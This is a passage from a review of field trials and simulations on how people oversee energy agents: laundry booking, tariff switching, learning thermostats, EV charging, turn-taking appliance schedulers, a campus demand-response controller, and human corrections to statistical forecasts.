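*Doing the Laundry with Agents*, by Costanza, Fischer and colleagues, describes a laundry agent that worked from a booking calendar. A user chose a washing programme and saw its predicted price in every slot for the next seven days, coloured from green for cheap to red for expensive. Once the user booked a slot, the agent charged a simulated battery when electricity was cheap so that the wash could run on stored power. The battery slowly lost its charge, so the agent needed the time of the wash to avoid charging too early. The agent revised its plan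 every 15 minutes.

If the predicted price of a booked wash rose by more than a set amount, by default 50 pence, the agent sent an alert. Some of the text messages also offered a cheaper slot, which the user could accept by replying "GO". Nobody did, though some people moved their wash after an alert by picking a new slot from the calendar themselves. One student said he wanted to see the alternatives, but thought he would have left the choice to the agent after using the system for longer.

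Participants made 155 bookings, on average about 26 hours ahead. They ran 26 washes without booking, or 23 per cent of the total. That implies only about 113 washes, so people apparently booked many more slots than they used. The same student admitted to booking several slots in a row to keep his options open. This is a sensible way to cope with a rigid calendar, but it makes the agent prepare for washes that never happen. Five of the ten participants always washed within about half an hour of the booked time, while others were occasionally several hours out.

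Most participants never connected their bookings with the battery. They thought the calendar was for organising themselves, so they had little reason to delete bookings they no longer needed. Some planned too much. One woman didn't wash her curtains on a good drying day because the electricity price was high, and she ran smaller loads because they were easier to plan.

Costanza and colleagues suggest letting people book a looser time frame instead of an exact slot. In their model the battery leaked 2 watts, so keeping it ready for four extra hours would waste 8 watt-hours, less than 1 per cent of its capacity. But the agent would have to finish charging before the time frame began, so it would have fewer cheap hours to choose from.

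### Correcting the forecast instead of the decision

In the tariff trials, the agent decided which electricity tariff, or pricing scheme, a home should be on the next day. A real switch took about 17 days in Britain at the time, so the daily switches were imaginary and affected only the trial budget. Alan, Costanza and colleagues (2015), in *Tariff Agent*, offered three levels of autonomy, which participants could change whenever they liked:

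- At the suggestion-only level, the agent sent a text message proposing a tariff and switched only if the user replied "Yes".
- At the semi-autonomous level, it switched first and sent a text message afterwards, and the user could take back control on the website.
- At the fully autonomous level, it switched without sending a message about it.

If the user ignored a message, the old tariff stayed in place at the first level, where the user was in the loop, but the new tariff took effect at the second, where the user was on the loop.

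Everyone started with suggestions only. Five of the ten people in the first trial and four of the twelve in the second moved to the semi-autonomous level, mostly because they were busy. Nobody in either trial chose full autonomy. The two higher levels differed only in that the semi-autonomous agent texted people what it had done, so the people who moved up were content for the agent to act without permission as long as it told them.

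People accepted about two-thirds of the 15 suggestions texted to them in the first trial and 38 per cent of the 139 texted in the second. These figures exaggerate the fall, because people in the second trial also accepted 49 suggestions on the website before the agent had sent a message. If those are included, they accepted about 54 per cent.

The agent chose a tariff using a deliberately simple forecast of the next day's electricity use. In *Managing Energy Tariffs with Agents*, a shorter report on the second trial, Alan, Costanza and colleagues explain that the forecast equals the use on the last complete day. On a Sunday the agent would therefore predict Monday's use from Saturday's, so a Saturday spent doing laundry would make the forecast too high. The user could replace the forecast with a better one, and the website immediately showed what each tariff would then cost.

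Suppose that tariff A costs 20 pence a day plus 20 pence per kilowatt-hour, and tariff B costs 80 pence a day plus 10 pence per kilowatt-hour. If the agent expects the home to use 10 kilowatt-hours tomorrow, it will choose B, at £1.80 instead of £2.20. But the family will be away and use only 2, which would cost 60 pence on A and £1 on B. If they tell the agent that they will use very little, it can work out the tariff without them having to know the prices.

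Eleven of the twelve people in the second trial corrected the forecast at least once, and the twelfth had very regular habits. They made 110 corrections, and in 85 of those cases (77 per cent) the home ended up on the cheapest tariff. The agent's recommendations were right 65 per cent of the time on average. This suggests that the corrections helped, but people chose when to make them and may have done so on days when the best tariff was easy to see. Over the whole trial, participants were on the best tariff 61 per cent of the time, slightly less than the 65 per cent they would have reached by following every recommendation. With twelve people and large differences between them, that gap could easily be chance.

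Several participants wrongly believed that the agent was learning their habits over days or weeks and would become more accurate. This belief gives people a reason to stop correcting the forecast while it still needs correcting. Another participant adapted to the agent. She saw a notice too late to change the next day's tariff, which suited higher use than hers, so she postponed her laundry by a day to take advantage of it.

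When the researchers asked about wrong choices, participants mostly held themselves responsible, although the researchers had designed the agent to make mistakes. People may well feel this way when they have chosen the agent's level of autonomy and could have corrected its forecast. When users take responsibility for an agent's mistakes, a company that counts complaints will underestimate how often its agent is wrong.

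### Heating that learns from a press

The heating trial affected people more directly, since the agent could make them cold. *It is too Hot* (Alan, Shann and colleagues, 2016) reports on 30 homes where prices changed every half hour and ranged from 5 to 35 pence. The researchers assigned the homes in turn to three thermostat designs, ten to each.

In the manual design, people used sliders to set how warm the house should be at each of four prices. The other two designs estimated those temperatures from people's button presses. In the "direct learning" design, each press of plus or minus updated the estimate for the current price, and the thermostat moved to the new estimate. Because the algorithm treated single presses as unreliable, a user sometimes had to press several times to move the setting by half a degree. In the "indirect learning" design, each press also updated the estimate, but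 the thermostat kept to the user's exact setting for an hour before moving to its estimate for the price at that time.

All three designs also had a "boost" button that turned the heating on for an hour without affecting the learning. The designers meant it for exceptions, so it depended on people knowing what counted as one. Many people used it as intended, on cold mornings. But some pressed it because electricity was cheap. The algorithm was designed to learn that kind of preference, but the thermostat ignored these presses.

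The learning algorithm considered only price and temperature, but people also turned the heating up before a shower, down while cooking, and off when they went out. One participant came home to a house that was far too warm and guessed correctly that the thermostat had learned to heat it at that price. Another wanted the house cooler at night, but the model didn't account for the time of day.

Some participants wrongly thought the thermostat was matching temperatures to times and days, as some commercial thermostats do, and overlooked the role of price. This mistake was more common with the indirect design, where the thermostat kept to the user's chosen temperature for an hour, which hid how each press changed the learned settings. Two doctoral students with technical backgrounds made the mistake, while an antiques dealer who had used the direct design described the learning accurately. The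 researchers infer that seeing the algorithm's response directly may help people understand it, which is plausible but based on only a handful of interviews.

The usage records don't show which design was best. Households with the indirect design spent an average of £30 of their budgets, compared with £55 in each of the other groups, but the difference was not statistically significant. The weather, the insulation and the people varied too much for groups of ten to give a clear result.

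### A departure time and a required charge

An electric car gives a scheduling agent more freedom than a washing machine or a heating system, because most cars are parked for longer than they need to charge. In managed charging, an agent decides when the car charges, within limits that the driver sets. The driver usually enters when the car must be ready and how much charge it must have by then.

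Suppose that a driver plugs in at six in the evening with the battery 40 per cent full and asks for 80 per cent by seven the next morning. The battery holds 70 kilowatt-hours, so the car needs 28. The charger can deliver 7 in an hour. Ignoring losses, the agent solves

minimise Σ c_t·x_t, subject to 0 ≤ x_t ≤ 7 and Σ x_t ≥ 28

where x_t is the energy delivered in hour t, c_t is the price in that hour, and both sums run over the 13 hours before departure. The departure time fixes which hours are in the sum, and the required charge fixes the 28. The car needs only four of the 13 hours, so the agent can choose the cheapest four, say from two to six in the morning.

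The optimiser treats the driver's numbers as exact, and its objective doesn't favour finishing early or charging more than required. If the driver is called out at four in the morning, the battery is 60 per cent full. If the car had started charging when the driver plugged it in, it would have been ready by ten in the evening. A designer can reduce this risk by making the agent charge to a minimum level immediately and optimise only the rest. In this example, a minimum of 50 per cent would take one hour of charging at the expensive rate.

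The opposite mistake is harder to detect. A driver who was once caught without enough charge may enter eleven at night as the departure time, although the car never leaves before seven in the morning. The agent then has to fit four hours of charging into a five-hour window when demand is mostly high. The car is always ready, so the driver has no reason to correct the setting. The agent could find the error only by comparing the departure times entered with the times the car is actually unplugged.

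Defaults cause a similar loss. If the app starts with "100 per cent by seven" and the driver leaves it there, the car needs 42 kilowatt-hours and six hours of charging, so the agent has less freedom to schedule the charging than it would with the driver's true requirement. The agent also can't distinguish a driver who chose seven o'clock from one who never opened the settings. Recording which values the driver has confirmed would help, since an untouched default is weak evidence of when the driver leaves home.

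Sometimes no schedule can satisfy the request. If the driver plugs in at midnight and must leave at three, the charger can deliver at most 21 kilowatt-hours. A strict optimiser would return no plan, so the designer has to provide a fallback, such as charging at full power immediately and warning the driver that the battery will reach only 70 per cent. The driver also needs a way to reject a valid plan. A "charge now" button does this, but as with the boost button, the reason for a press is unclear, because the driver may have one urgent trip or a lasting distrust of the agent.

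In Bailey and colleagues' Canadian experiment, automatic control of devices, including car chargers, saved more than five times as much as leaving households to respond themselves. The savings are for the whole home, so they don't show how much of the difference came from car chargers.

A charging plan that works for one car may also cause problems when a whole street follows it. If 1,000 agents receive the same low price for two in the morning, their cars will start charging together and add 7 megawatts of demand. When enough households respond to a cheap hour, their demand raises the price until the hour is no longer cheap.

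### Two households that want the same hours

Perera, de Nijs and Garcia (2026) study the same problem in *Hybrid Human-Agent Social Dilemmas in Energy Markets*, using theory and computer simulations without human participants. Their agents schedule household appliances instead of cars.

Their simplest example has two households, each with an appliance that draws 5 kilowatts for 10 hours. Both prefer to start in hour 2. Electricity costs $5 per kilowatt-hour when total demand is 5 kilowatts or less, and $10 when it is higher. These prices are unrealistic but make the sums easy. Each hour of delay past hour 2 costs a household $30 in inconvenience.

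If both households start in hour 2, each uses 50 kilowatt-hours at $10 per kilowatt-hour and pays $500, for a total of $1,000. If one waits until hour 12, when the other has finished, both buy electricity at $5 per kilowatt-hour and pay $250 each. The household that waited also loses its preferred time, an inconvenience valued at $300, so its cost is $550 and the total is $800.

Neither household will delay on its own. Each hour of delay gives a household one hour at the low price, which saves it $25 but causes $30 of inconvenience. Its total cost therefore rises by $5 an hour, from $500 with no delay to $550 with the full ten hours. Each hour of delay also saves the other household $25, so together they gain $50 and lose $30, but the household that decides whether to wait receives only half of the gain.

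This makes the $1,000 outcome a Nash equilibrium, meaning no household can do better by changing only its own choice. Smarter agents don't remove the problem if each one minimises its own household's cost. When Perera and colleagues simulated learning agents of this kind on 130 days, with several appliances and Australian price data, the highest cost for a group of six was more than double the highest cost under an optimal central plan.

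### When it pays to take turns

The households face the same choice every day, so they could take turns waiting. Each would then pay $250 one day and $550 the other, for a two-day total of $800, compared with $1,000 if neither ever waits.

Perera and colleagues study when this arrangement can last using a game in which two households each either keep their preferred time or move away from it. If both keep it, each has a congestion cost, which is set to 1. If only one moves, it avoids congestion but has an inconvenience cost of 1 + p, and the other has no extra cost. If both move, they cause congestion at the worse time, and each has both costs, a total of 2 + p. In the dollar example, congestion costs each household $250 and inconvenience costs $300, which is 1.2 times as much, so p is 0.2.

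The game is a dilemma when p is between 0 and 1. If p is above 0, a household that moves alone is worse off than if it had stayed, but the pair still gains as long as p is below 1, because 1 + p is then less than the total congestion cost of 2.

For repeated play, future costs count for less than present ones. A discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, gives tomorrow's cost as a fraction of today's, and can also stand for the chance that the game continues for another day. The household that waits first has the worse deal. It pays 1 + p today, nothing tomorrow, 1 + p the day after and so on, which adds up to (1 + p)/(1 − δ²). If both households always keep their preferred time, each pays 1 every day, or 1/(1 − δ). Taking turns is better for the first to wait if

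(1 + p)/(1 − δ²) < 1/(1 − δ)

Since 1 − δ² equals (1 − δ)(1 + δ), this simplifies to p < δ. In the dollar example, tomorrow has to count for more than a fifth as much as today.

Meeting the condition makes turn-taking possible but does not guarantee it. Two households that always keep their preferred time are still in equilibrium, and two that copy each other from the same starting choice will never alternate. To take turns, one has to start by waiting and the other by staying, and each can then copy what the other did the day before. In 1,000 simulations with p at 0.5, most populations of learners ended up in the congested outcome when δ was 0.51, just above the threshold. With δ at 0.95, more populations learned to take turns.

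### Paying an agent to wait its turn

The designer of a household's agent can change what the agent learns to optimize for, even though the household can't easily become more patient. Perera and colleagues do this by adding a bonus to the agent's reward. The bonus is a number used in the software's learning process, not a payment.

The agent first calculates its cost of cooperation, which is what it paid minus what it would have paid for the choice that was best for itself, given everyone else's demand. In the dollar example, an agent that waits pays $550 when it could have paid $500, so its cost of cooperation is $50. It earns the bonus only if it has borne such a cost, its own cost is lower than its recent average, and the cost to others is lower than their average too. The bonus is

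I = Ω × cost of cooperation / own cost

where Ω is a large number that the designer chooses. Over two days of taking turns, an agent in the dollar example bears $50 of cooperation costs out of a total cost of $800, so the bonus is Ω/16. The conditions keep the agent from earning a bonus for sacrifices that help nobody.

The agent needs only the total demand and the price to check the conditions. It doesn't have to know which appliances the neighbours own or when they prefer to run them, which is good for privacy. With two households, each can work out from total demand what the other did, but on a street of 100 homes the total would not show whose turn it was.

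The simulated populations learned to take turns even when δ was 0.51, with Ω at 100. This cut costs by about 25 per cent when p was 0.5. Agents also learned to take turns in a more detailed simulation of two households with one appliance each.

The household may not realise how much its agent's objective has changed. In that detailed simulation, an agent that qualified for the bonus learned from its actual cost multiplied by 0.01 and the bonus multiplied by 0.99. Turn-taking leaves the household better off when p is below δ. If the household is less patient than that, the same bonus could teach its agent to wait first even though the household would not benefit from waiting.

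### When only some households adopt the agents

Households buy such agents one at a time, so the first will share the grid with others that minimise only their own costs. To model this, Perera and colleagues gave the bonus to one of two populations and left the other with ordinary rewards. Both had lower costs than when neither had the bonus. When δ was low, the population without the bonus gained more, because agents with the bonus were more likely to be the first to wait.

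The formulas show how uneven the gain can be. The average daily costs below are weighted by the discount factor and assume that p is 0.5 and the adopter waits first.

| Discount factor δ | Each household, if neither waits | Adopter | Non-adopter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.51 |
| 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.73 |

When households are impatient, the adopter saves only 1 per cent, while its neighbour's extra cost falls by almost half. Perera and colleagues conclude that adopters are not penalised, which is true here, but such a small saving gives households little reason to buy the device. A utility that wanted people to adopt it might have to share some of the neighbours' gain with early buyers.

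An adopter loses little if the neighbour never takes a turn waiting. Its agent waits on the first day and then copies the neighbour, so it loses p once ($50 in the dollar example) and afterwards keeps its preferred time like everybody else.

Copying works less well when a willing neighbour makes a mistake. If the household whose turn it is to wait forgets and runs its appliance at the preferred time, both households have kept their preferred time. Both then copy that choice every day afterwards, at $500 each. The simple strategies in the game cannot resume turn-taking after one lapse. In the laundry trial, people ran almost a quarter of their washes without booking them.

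## A facility manager who steers a group of buildings

Unlike a group of neighbouring households, a university campus usually has a facility manager who can decide whose rooms should get warmer. *Human-on-the-loop Distributed Control of Grid-Interactive Buildings for Demand Response Participation* (Mazarei Saadabadi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a controller that lets this manager decide how far a campus joins a demand response event. The manager sets the power of one lead building. The other buildings follow by comparing their comfort levels with those of neighbouring buildings, without ever receiving the manager's decision.

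The manager is in the loop when the campus joins an event, then on the loop afterwards, and can revise the target. The researchers tested the controller only in simulation and scripted the manager's decisions in advance, so the results show how the buildings respond but not how a real manager would behave.

### Sharing discomfort equally

The buildings can't simply copy the lead building's temperature, because they have different normal temperatures and some can tolerate more warming than others. They compare a comfort index instead:

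comfort index = (temperature − setpoint + tolerance) / (2 × tolerance)

The index is 0 at the coolest acceptable temperature, 0.5 at the setpoint and 1 at the warmest acceptable temperature. A building set to 24 ± 2°C that has warmed to 25°C has an index of (25 − 24 + 2)/4 = 0.75. One set to 22 ± 1°C reaches 0.75 at 22.5°C, since (22.5 − 22 + 1)/2 = 0.75. Each building is halfway from its setpoint to its warmest acceptable temperature, so buildings that match the lead building's index share discomfort equally.

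It doesn't mean splitting the power reduction equally. The table gives the long-run result of a 250-kilowatt reduction, calculated from the simulation's building parameters.

| Building | Setting (°C) | Normal power (kW) | Reduction (kW) | Warming (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead | 25 ± 2 | 133 | 39 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 23 ± 3 | 179 | 56 | 2.2 |
| 2 | 24 ± 1 | 192 | 23 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 25 ± 2 | 140 | 41 | 1.5 |
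| 4 | 24 ± 3 | 192 | 70 | 2.2 |
| 5 | 23 ± 1 | 200 | 21 | 0.7 |

Buildings 2 and 4 normally draw the same power, but building 4's cut is three times as large, mainly because somebody entered a wider tolerance for it. If its staff narrowed the tolerance to 1°C, its cut would fall from 70 to 23 kilowatts. Whoever sets the tolerances therefore decides how the cuts are divided among the buildings, probably long before the event happens.

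### Limiting the manager's request

The manager sets the lead building's target by dividing the campus target by 6.43, the ratio of the total reduction to the lead building's own. For a campus target of 250 kilowatts, the lead building has to cut 38.9 kilowatts.

That request then passes through a governor, which limits a human command before it reaches the agents. *Constraint Enforcement via Reference Governor in Dynamic Mode Adaptive Control* (2026) describes the classical form. The governor predicts how the system would respond to a new command, then moves from the old command towards the new one only as far as the system's limits allow. The campus governor is simpler and makes no predictions. It keeps the lead building's power between its normal level and 40 kilowatts below it, and once a second it updates

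new power = old power + (requested power − old power), with the change limited to 0.25 kW

The 38.9-kilowatt cut therefore takes about two and a half minutes. If the manager asked the campus for a 300-kilowatt cut, the lead building's share would be 46.7 kilowatts, but the governor would cap it at 40, and the campus would deliver about 257. Because the governor never lets the lead building exceed its normal power, the manager can't use it to pre-cool the campus. California's electricity market also limits its operators' manual changes.

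The governor can't detect an error in the 6.43 ratio. If building 4's staff had narrowed its tolerance and the manager still divided by the old ratio, the campus would deliver about 203 kilowatts instead of 250. The ratio is also harder to set for real buildings than for simulated ones. In *Unlocking demand response in commercial buildings* (2023), de Chalendar, McMahon and colleagues raised cooling setpoints by 2°F (about 1.1°C). Daily cooling loads fell by 13 to 28 per cent in four office buildings but only 3 to 4 per cent in two laboratory buildings. *Data-driven energy efficiency and flexibility in commercial buildings* reports a similar spread, 4 to 29 per cent, across seven buildings at Stanford. A manager would have to check the ratio against meter readings and correct it.

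### How each building follows

Control engineers call this arrangement leader-follower consensus. Some buildings receive the lead building's comfort index directly, and the rest receive only those of other followers. Each building adds up its differences from the buildings it hears from:

gap = Σ weight × (own index − neighbour's index)

Suppose a building at 0.60 receives readings from the lead building at 0.80 and another follower at 0.70. With equal weights of 1, its gap is −0.20 − 0.10 = −0.30. It is cooler than its neighbours, so it cuts its power and warms up. If a chain of links connects the lead building to every other building, the gaps are all zero only when every building matches the lead building.

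The gap alone is not enough. A building at 0.60 that is already warming fast should ease off, or it will overshoot. The rule therefore uses two terms,

change in power = k₁ × gap + k₂ × rate of change of the gap

where k₁ and k₂ are positive constants chosen for each building. The buildings exchange their comfort indices but not the rates at which these are changing, and calculating a rate from successive readings of a noisy thermometer is unreliable. Each building has to estimate it.

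### Why an unknown command defeats the usual observer

An observer is software that estimates an unmeasured quantity by running a model of the system alongside the real one and correcting the model when its predictions are wrong. An ordinary observer needs data on whatever is acting on the system. When the manager cuts the lead building's power, the building warms, but its neighbours' models don't include the cut, so their estimates lag behind. Each follower's model also leaves out its neighbours' power changes.

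Engineers can use observers to estimate hidden inputs, but conventional linear observers work only if the input immediately affects the first rate of change of something measured. This requirement, called the observer-matching condition, fails here. The problem is like tracking a car from its position alone while a stranger works the pedals. When the stranger presses the accelerator, only the acceleration changes at that moment, not the position or speed. Similarly, the manager's command changes how quickly the lead building's power rises or falls, which first affects the acceleration of the comfort index.

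*Higher-order sliding mode observer design for linear time-invariant multivariable systems* (2021) explains that simple sliding-mode observers have the same limitation and presents a more elaborate design without it. Mazarei Saadabadi and colleagues use a design of this second kind, called super-twisting. If e is the measured gap minus the estimated gap, the estimates change as follows:

estimated gap: rate of change = r + κ₁·√|e|·sign(e)

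estimated rate r: rate of change = a·r + c·b·u + κ₂·sign(e)

Here u is the building's own change in power, a and b describe its thermal behaviour, c is the sum of its weights, and κ₁ and κ₂ set the strength of the corrections. An ordinary observer corrects in proportion to the error, so a steady hidden push leaves a lasting error. The κ₂ term has the same strength however small the error is. If it is stronger than any possible hidden push, it drives the error to zero, in this case within 28.4 seconds. The governor helps make that possible because it limits how fast the manager can change the lead building's power, which limits the hidden push.

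It may be easier for each building to calculate how fast its own comfort index is changing and send that rate to its neighbours with the index. In the paper's thermal model, the rate depends only on the building's temperature, its power and the weather. The result would be only as good as the thermal model, but the observer depends on that model too.

### What happened in the simulation

The simulated day had a constant outdoor temperature of 30°C and an event from 4 to 8 p.m., modelled on programmes of the utility Southern California Edison. The six buildings normally drew 1,037 kilowatts.

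When the manager accepted a request for a 250-kilowatt reduction and kept to it, the reduction rose briefly to 257 kilowatts and ended at 249. No comfort index rose above 0.86, and the largest difference between any two was 0.060, at 4.19 p.m.

In two other runs, the manager lowered the commitment to 200 kilowatts partway through. In one, the manager made the change at 4.30, while the buildings were still adjusting to the first target and saving 254 kilowatts. The savings fell to 191 kilowatts at 5.09 and did not stay within 5 kilowatts of the new target until 5.41, more than an hour after the change. In the other, the manager made the change at 6.00, and the savings were within 5 kilowatts of the new target by 6.16 and fell no lower than 196.

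The researchers also replaced their observer with an ordinary one. The buildings still reached agreement, but the largest difference between them grew to 0.137, the reduction overshot to 289 kilowatts, and the rebound after the event rose from 7 to 39 kilowatts. This comparison favours the new observer, because a faster setting would have made the ordinary one more accurate. Faster settings usually amplify sensor noise, but the simulation had none.

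### The conditions behind the guarantees

Mazarei Saadabadi and colleagues also prove that, whatever the manager requests through the governor, every comfort index will stay between 0.413 and 0.962 and no building will use more than 64 per cent of its maximum power. The proof assumes that:

- the temperature measurements are exact and the thermal model is correct;
- the controller works continuously, although real controllers act at intervals;
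- a chain of links connects the lead building to every follower;
- the buildings start at their normal settings, with the observers' initial errors within small limits;
- the outdoor temperature stays within 0.25°C of 30°C and changes by no more than 1°C an hour.

Even then, the buildings match the lead building exactly only after the manager's target and the weather have settled.

The weather condition is the hardest to meet. The manager sets the lead building's power rather than its thermostat, so in the model each extra degree outdoors eventually adds a degree indoors. In a 250-kilowatt event, the lead building ends up about half a degree below its upper limit. At 33°C outdoors, the building would eventually pass that limit even without an event, because the governor would hold it to the normal power calculated for 30°C. The followers would copy it. A controller for a real summer afternoon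 would have to keep recalculating the normal power.

The researchers also chose the simulated buildings' heat storage so that comfort would adjust within the event. A heavier building would adjust more slowly.

### Should the manager just tell every building?

Mazarei Saadabadi and colleagues argue that the followers cannot know the command because it is a human decision. But even if the decision is hard to predict, the manager can send it to every building once it is made. *Tracking Control for Multi-Agent Consensus with an Active Leader and Variable Topology* (2007), an early paper on the problem, had already shown the value of knowing the leader's input. Followers that knew it could track the leader, but for followers that didn't, the method could only estimate how far off they would be.

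The paper's practical reason is that communicating only with neighbours saves on communication equipment. But the buildings already exchange comfort indices over those links, and could include a target of 0.86 in the same messages. Each building would convert the target into its own thermostat setting and could hold that setting as the weather changed.

*Assessing the performance of global thermostat adjustment in commercial buildings* analyses nearly 900 experiments with direct commands in eight university buildings in Michigan and North Carolina. Researchers changed the thermostat setpoints throughout each building. Temperature and humidity could stay comfortable, although fans and reheating sometimes used extra energy. The tests show that sending setpoints works, but they didn't try to equalise discomfort between buildings.

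The closest comparison of the two approaches comes from robotics. In *Human Control of Leader-Based Swarms* (Walker, Amraii and colleagues, 2013), people steered groups of robots by controlling a leader. In one version the robots copied the leader, or a neighbour that had already done so, and in the other each robot matched the average of its neighbours. Copying was significantly more effective at reaching the goals, while averaging kept the group closer together. In the simulations in *Explicit vs. Tacit Leadership in Influencing the Behavior of Swarms* (Amraii, Walker and colleagues, 2014), averaging was much slower but tolerated noise slightly better. Its advantage with noise did not appear when people did the steering.

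Keeping a campus's buildings at similar temperatures as they warm up is useful because it spreads discomfort fairly. A manager could get much of the same benefit by raising every building's target temperature in small steps. Mazarei Saadabadi and colleagues compared two observers but did not compare their controller with a direct command, so they have not shown that the controller is worth its extra complexity.

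Averaging also spreads local decisions. If staff in one building override the event, as householders do with their thermostats, the buildings that include that building in their averages will cool down too. With a direct command, the override affects only that building.

Withholding the command does not keep it secret either. *Distributed Unknown Input Observer Design* (2026) notes that filtering a sliding-mode observer's correction gives an estimate of the hidden input.

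The people in the other buildings may have the most to gain from being told about an event. Researchers who had run such experiments on two campuses recalled in *Why Has Advanced Commercial HVAC Control Not Yet Achieved Its Promise?* (Henze, Kircher and Braun, 2024) that some building managers and occupants were protective of their spaces, so the researchers left sensitive areas out. The paper also warns that a frustrated operator can disable a controller. An operator who sees the temperature rise without having heard of the event has more reason to do so. QCoefficient, a company discussed in the paper, calculates the day's setpoints in advance and has a building operator screen them before sending them out, partly to build trust.

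### What the manager would need to see

The manager's screen should show both the command requested and the command the governor passed on. Otherwise, a manager who asks for 300 kilowatts may promise the utility 300 and deliver 257. The screen should also list each building's comfort index, temperature, tolerance and share of the reduction, because an index of 0.86 can correspond to a warming of 0.7°C in one building and 2.2°C in another.

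A forecast of the response matters even more. After the early revision in the simulation, a manager who looked at the meters at 5.09 would have seen 191 kilowatts instead of the promised 200 and might naturally have asked for more, although the shortfall was about to correct itself. Researchers who study robot swarms call the benefit of leaving a system alone for a while "neglect benevolence". Nagavalli, Luo and colleagues proved that it exists for a class of linear systems in *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Robotic Swarms* (2014). They also argued that people are poor at judging when to give a new command, so software should help them. *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Swarms in the Presence of Latency* found that displaying the swarm's predicted state helped remove the effects of delayed feedback in a foraging task.

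On the campus, a useful message at 4.30 would be "200 kW requested, 254 now, expected low of 191 at 5.09, steady from 5.41". Waiting until six to revise the target made the change smoother, but the campus reached the new target 35 minutes later than with the early revision. A manager who is revising the target because an air conditioner is failing should not wait.

*Human Control of Robot Swarms with Dynamic Leaders* (Walker, Amraii and colleagues, 2014) found that operators performed just as well when they received less information about the swarm. For most of an event, a facility manager might likewise need only a campus total, a forecast and a warning about the buildings nearest their limits.

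In *Human-in-the-Loop Simulation for Real-Time Exploration of HVAC Demand Flexibility*, Zhou, Du and colleagues (2025) built a dashboard that comes close to this for one simulated university building. The user can change setpoints and operating hours while watching temperature, power and a simulated baseline. Raising the setpoint by 1°C from noon to two cut energy use in those hours by 17.4 per cent. Energy use then rebounded briefly, and the saving over the whole day was about 1 per cent. A small group of researchers and engineers liked the dashboard in a pilot test, but they were not facility managers handling a real event. A real manager would also have only an estimated baseline, so the dashboard should show the baseline's margin of error.

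## People who correct statistical forecasts

A grid operator who adds 200 megawatts to a forecast may make it better or worse. The best evidence on such corrections comes from companies that forecast sales of each product. Software makes a first forecast, usually from past sales alone, and employees called demand planners change it if they know something the sales history doesn't show, such as a coming promotion. The forecasting researchers Fildes and Goodwin also list less promising reasons for changing it, including a large error in the previous forecast and a bias towards optimism.

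### What a correction adds

The value added by a correction is the software's error minus the final forecast's error, ignoring whether each forecast was too high or too low:

value added = |software forecast − outcome| − |final forecast − outcome|

Suppose the software forecasts sales of 100, the planner raises this to 120, and the company sells 108. The software was wrong by 8 and the planner by 12, so the correction increased the error by 4. The planner was right to raise the forecast but raised it too much. Any final forecast between 100 and 116 would have beaten the software. In general, a correction in the right direction helps if it is less than twice as large as needed, while a correction in the wrong direction adds its whole size to the error.

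*Phorecaster365* (2026), a design for forecasting drug sales, uses the same measure and requires both errors to refer to the same product, period and lead time. The outcome needs as much care as the forecasts, because recorded consumption may not reflect demand when stocks run out, as *A Novel Hybrid Approach to Contraceptive Demand Forecasting* (2025) warns. For example, if people ask for 120 packs at a clinic that has 108, its records will show at most 108 handed out.

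Correcting a grid forecast can change the demand being forecast. In the July example, the operator's extra 200 megawatts raised the forecast from 20,000 to 20,200 and triggered a demand response event. Suppose the event cut demand from 20,150 to 20,050. The correction then increased the forecast error by 100 megawatts (from 50 to 150) relative to metered demand, but reduced it by 100 (from 150 to 50) relative to what demand would have been without the event.

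### The records of four companies

*Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) is the main study of real corrections. It covers more than 60,000 forecasts and outcomes from four companies, and corrections improved average accuracy in three of them. Larger corrections tended to help more, while smaller ones often reduced accuracy. Upward corrections were much less likely to help than downward ones and more often went in the wrong direction.

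A working paper from the same project, *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006), has more detail, though its figures may differ slightly from the published ones. Three manufacturers, of drugs, food and household products, forecast each product's sales a month ahead, and a retailer forecast a week ahead. In each company, a simple program extrapolated past sales, then staff, usually including people from forecasting, marketing, production and sales, met to agree the final figure. The manufacturers changed between 61 and 92 per cent of their forecasts. The retailer changed 8 per cent in one group of products and 14 per cent in another.

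The table gives the errors of the forecasts that people changed, as a percentage of actual sales.

| Corrections | Median error, software | Median error, final | Mean error, software | Mean error, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, upward | 20.2 | 17.6 | 29.1 | 39.6 |
| Manufacturers, downward | 20.7 | 15.7 | 46.9 | 26.6 |
| Retailer, upward | 21.2 | 43.2 | 32.1 | 64.9 |
| Retailer, downward | 25.0 | 20.9 | 40.9 | 28.5 |

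The manufacturers' upward corrections lowered the median error but raised the mean, because a few of them were badly wrong. The rise in the mean is partly due to measuring errors as percentages, which penalises forecasts that are too high more than those that are too low. Forecasting 200 when 100 are sold is an error of 100 per cent, while forecasting 100 when 200 are sold is an error of 50 per cent. But counting the corrections that went in the wrong direction also shows optimism. Of the retailer's upward corrections, 51 per cent should have been downward or not made at all, while 21 per cent of its downward corrections went the wrong way.

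The size of a correction matters partly because planners make big changes when they have reliable information. The manufacturers' larger upward corrections were in the right direction 74 per cent of the time, compared with 55 per cent for the smaller ones. Fildes and colleagues tested the effect of banning small corrections by removing the smallest half from later data. Accuracy improved little and sometimes fell, because the ban left very damaging upward corrections in place and removed small downward ones that had mostly been right.

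People probably make some small corrections in response to random variation alone. The working paper reviews laboratory studies in which participants saw patterns in such variation and changed forecasts without new information. In one of these studies, by Lim and O'Connor, participants kept changing forecasts even though a display showed that their changes were reducing accuracy and costing them money.

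In many periods the retailer's staff also confused the forecast with the decision about how much to stock, so some of their "corrections" were safety margins. A grid operator who raises a load forecast out of caution, as California's operators may, creates the same confusion. A figure that includes a safety margin should exceed demand on average, so scoring it as a forecast makes sensible caution look like poor judgement. Fildes and colleagues recommend software that separates the forecast from the stocking decision.

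Value added can also be positive simply because the software was bad. The retailer's downward corrections cut the median error from 25.0 to 20.9 per cent, but repeating the previous week's sales would have cut it to 14.7 per cent. Some planners may have been making up for a poor program that the company could have replaced.

Later evidence is no more favourable. Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets (2025), in *Forecast value added in demand planning*, applied the same analysis to about 147,000 forecasts from six studies. Corrections typically improved accuracy and reduced bias for only just over half of the products, and results differed between datasets. This is weak support for having people review every forecast, but corrections could still bring large gains on products where people know something useful.

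### Giving up on software that makes mistakes

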